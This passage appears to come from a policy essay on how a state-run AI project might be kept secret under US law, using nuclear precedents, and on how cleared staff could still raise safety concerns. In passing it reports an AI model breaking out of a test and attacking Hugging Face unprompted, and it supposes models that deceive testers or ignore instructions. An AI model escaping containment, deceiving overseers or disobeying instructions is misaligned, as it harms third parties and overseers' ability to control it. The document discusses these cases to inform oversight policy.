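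To convict a company of communicating Restricted Data, prosecutors would have to show at least that it had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the company's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help show this. If so, lawyers might advise companies to stop publishing such warnings, and the public would learn less about the danger.

Zhang and Henderson's reading of the Act is plausible but untested. Warren's ruling binds no other court, and the Department of Energy's safeguard for private ideas might also cover a model's answers. A company would struggle to follow the Act, because staff without clearances can't look up which answers are secret. They therefore ask the government for clear thresholds and a testing process that small developers can use.

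The Act could delay or stop a model's release, but only because of the model's nuclear content. It does not cover training methods, or a model's skill at hacking or biology.

### Other ways to make AI research secret

The government would not need a new law to classify its own project. The executive order on ordinary secrets would normally cover companies' research under a secret government contract. The First Amendment would give little protection to researchers who published without review, because the Supreme Court upheld agreements that require this review in *Snepp*. The amendment would protect people outside the project much better, and officials could not use the order to classify an independent laboratory's ideas.

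Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent on a private invention and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation and could also challenge the order as a prior restraint, but that would be a harder case than Morland's because the inventor asked the government for a patent. For AI, the main weakness of these orders is that they depend on someone applying for a patent, and a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead.

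Export controls restrict sending technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with foreigners in the United States. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey 2025) lists export control law and emergency economic powers among the existing laws that bear on AI models. Export controls are easier to apply to a model's weights than to ideas. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A federal court agreed that the rule affected his freedom of speech, because researchers use such code to communicate.

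Appeal judges later distinguished Bernstein's program from object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case does not bind courts today, but Mark and Scher think a court would treat weights like object code, since people don't discuss ideas by exchanging billions of numbers. They expect training algorithms, which people write and study, to receive more protection. If they are right, the government could restrict a model's weights more easily than a paper about how its makers trained it.

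Congress could go further and make private AI research secret, as it did with nuclear information. Mark and Scher believe only Congress could do this, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of major economic or political importance. They doubt the President could rely on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed to secure supplies for national defence.

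de La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes a favourable view of the nuclear precedent. She credits the framework of the Atomic Energy Act with helping America to innovate and sell nuclear technology safely. But the 1954 Act, which she praises for this, loosened the 1946 controls so that private companies could take part. Her example therefore supports a limited law better than a sweeping one.

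Any such law would raise a First Amendment problem if the government used it to stop a private researcher from publishing a paper. Mark and Scher consider this a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. They wrote in 2025 that AI's destructive power had not been demonstrated as the bomb's had. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. That incident made the general danger easier to prove, but it would not show that one particular paper would cause a disaster.

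The government would have a better chance in court with a licensing system for releasing models. Even if courts treated a release as speech, officials could still refuse a licence, provided they followed clear standards, decided promptly, allowed court appeals and carried the burden of justifying the refusal.

Ordinary rule-making may be too slow for either scheme. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the public comments on it, and up to another 90 afterwards. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. The agency could then keep up with the technology, but the public would lose its chance to object to what the agency planned to make secret.

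### Writing the employees' letter from inside

Suppose one of the signers of the 2026 letter joins a state-run project. She has a clearance and access to intelligence, and the project classifies its test results and its progress. She wants to publish the letter's claims again under her own name. After prepublication review, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the letter | Could she write it? | Could she support it with evidence? | Could she confirm it to a journalist? |
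|---|---|---|---|
| AI could bring a much better future, but this is not guaranteed | Yes | Yes, from published work | Yes, as her opinion |
| The leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research | Only by citing what companies have already said publicly | Not with the project's results | No |
| AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it | Yes, as a general concern | Only with published examples | Not about the project's own models |
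| Companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone | Yes | Not with intelligence about foreign projects | Not about a rival's progress |
| The world lacks the tools to pace development | Probably | Not with secret research on such tools | Not if that would reveal the research |
| The US government should support an international effort to build them | Yes | Yes, with political and published technical arguments | Yes, as her opinion |

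She could still make the political request, but without the claim that made it urgent, because saying that the developers were close to automating AI research would reveal the state of a classified programme. She could cite the old company statements, but she could not tell readers whether they were still true. Reviewers might even object to the citation, much as the Atomic Energy Commission objected to Bethe's article in 1950.

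A journalist might show a scientist on the project a leaked report that the project's model now did most of its own research. The scientist would have to decline to comment, even if the report was false and denying it could prevent a panic.

She would also have fewer people to sign with her. thezvi reproduces a rough count in which 1,095 of about 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed, or 4 per cent. The same share of a team of 300 would be 12 people, and the project might not let them publish their names. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, called for more openness about training and companies' internal use of their models. He argued that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without this information. In a state-run project, most of that information would probably be secret.

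### What she would know about deployment

She would probably know about the first important deployment decision, because the project would use its new model for its own research and she might work with it every day. The letter's signers were most concerned about this use.

A researcher training the model would know much less about its military uses. Working for the government would not entitle her to learn which foreign networks the model was attacking or which targets it had helped to choose, because she would not need that information to train it. Anthropic's clearances likewise did not let it see the Pentagon's prompts. A colleague who adapted the model for one operation might learn only about that operation.

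A deployment can surprise employees even without classification. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that a 2026 deal between Google and the Pentagon "blindsided" and angered some of Google's staff. Those employees could discuss the deal once they knew about it, whereas a cleared researcher who learned of a secret operation could discuss it only with people authorised to hear about it.

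She would therefore be in a good position to warn about what the model could do, but not to judge how the government was using it. For example, she might report that the model sometimes ignored instructions without knowing that officials had already connected it to a weapon. The Chicago scientists had a similar difficulty in 1945.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945, but several companies and at least two countries can now build advanced AI. Most of China's known leading models have openly available weights, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think most leading developers in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical trends. Publishing those trends would give away little, though Fist, Khan and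 colleagues would withhold some new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

Aschenbrenner expected the gap between countries to widen because the leading American companies had stopped publishing their methods. He may be right about a few important methods, but that is a reason to protect those methods rather than everything the project learns.

The nuclear comparison works better for hardware. Leicht points out that AI depends on chips and large data centres, which a government can monitor and control much as it does uranium. Mark and Scher expect this control to weaken as people learn to train models on less specialised equipment. While it lasts, a government can slow its rivals by controlling chips and has less need to keep ideas secret.

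The government could also keep much less secret. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that security agencies can protect the secret data and applications they add to AI models without locking down the underlying models. This would leave most researchers free to discuss their work. Protecting only these additions would not be enough if the underlying model could design a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack without any secret data.

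AI may also discover secrets that a government is trying to keep. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a talk published on 13 November that confidentiality would protect technology less well than before, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a summary of a Japanese article. The article adds that AI has already independently reached some unpublished scientific findings. If many people had a model that could rediscover implosion, as the Pennsylvania physicists did, classifying it would achieve little. Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments may then have to focus on later steps, which for a nuclear weapon would include getting the plutonium or enriched uranium.

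A government can keep a bomb in storage for decades, but AI is useful only when people use it, and every use can expose something. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet that ensured attackers could not extract its secrets. Researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model by sending it questions. A government worried about this might keep its best models off the internet, and outsiders would then know even less about what those models could do.

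Because a government would use an AI system continuously, scientists' objections could still change how it was used months after it was first deployed, whereas the Szilard petition was useless once the bombs had fallen.

The project might also need fewer scientists. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values and a duty to obey the law. AI systems that replaced them could remove this restraint. They would also make compartmentalization easier, because fewer people would need to know about the work.

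This restraint was weak in the Manhattan Project, where the scientists who signed the petition still did their jobs. But the same workforce helped defeat the May-Johnson bill a few months later. If AI agents had done most of the work at Chicago and Oak Ridge, far fewer people could have written to Congress.

### Remedies

Cleared outside reviewers could examine evidence that the project's staff cannot publish. Leicht wants to divide control of advanced AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the President and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies, and reviewers could be part of such a system. Their independence would depend largely on who chose them and, as Oppenheimer's case showed, who could take away their clearances. They would be more independent if Congress appointed some of them for fixed terms and the project had to give Congress its reasons for withdrawing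 a clearance. They should also be able to publish their conclusions, even if the evidence stayed secret.

A protected route to Congress would help staff who learned of a danger. Current whistleblower law does not cover policy disputes, and a dangerous deployment can be legal. In *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo recommend a clear reporting channel and protection for people who disclose risks to public safety, even when nobody has broken a law or a company rule. Congress could adopt both ideas for cleared staff and allow those staff to take classified evidence to designated members or their cleared aides.

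A report to Congress is more useful when Congress has a decision to make. LawAI's proposal would require "advice and consent" for major government AI deployments, a term that usually refers to the Senate's power over treaties and appointments. A researcher's warning could then influence a vote on deployment. In 1944, the few legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project could decide only its funding.

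A state-run AI project could keep its methods secret but publish its safety findings. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure and want disclosure laws to focus on how companies manage risks. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally. Developers would also confidentially send the Department of Commerce summaries of the catastrophic risks of that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A state-run project could follow similar rules, but someone outside it would have to receive the reports.

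The line between methods and findings is not always clear. If the project announced that its model had deceived its testers, a rival would learn something about how capable the model was, and might learn how to reproduce the behaviour if the project also published the exact test. In most cases the project could report what happened and how serious it was without explaining how to reproduce it. This rule would let the researcher support the letter's claim about losing control, though not necessarily its claim about how close the project was to automating research.

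Officials could still hide an unwelcome safety finding by labeling it a method. They should therefore have to give a reason for each deletion, and an outside reviewer should settle disputes.

A fixed deadline for answering staff objections would prevent the kind of delay that Szilard's petition met. It would have to be counted from the day staff submitted the objection, because otherwise each office could hold the papers before the count began. It would also have to be short. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed the 2026 letter, expects significantly more consequential models every couple of weeks, so a reply after three months might concern a model the project had already replaced.

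The deadline would work best if the project could not begin a disputed deployment until someone with authority had answered in writing, with copies to the reviewers and Congress. The government would need an exception for emergencies, and officials might overuse it or send empty replies. Even a careful answer might not change the decision, but officials would have to give their reasons before they acted.
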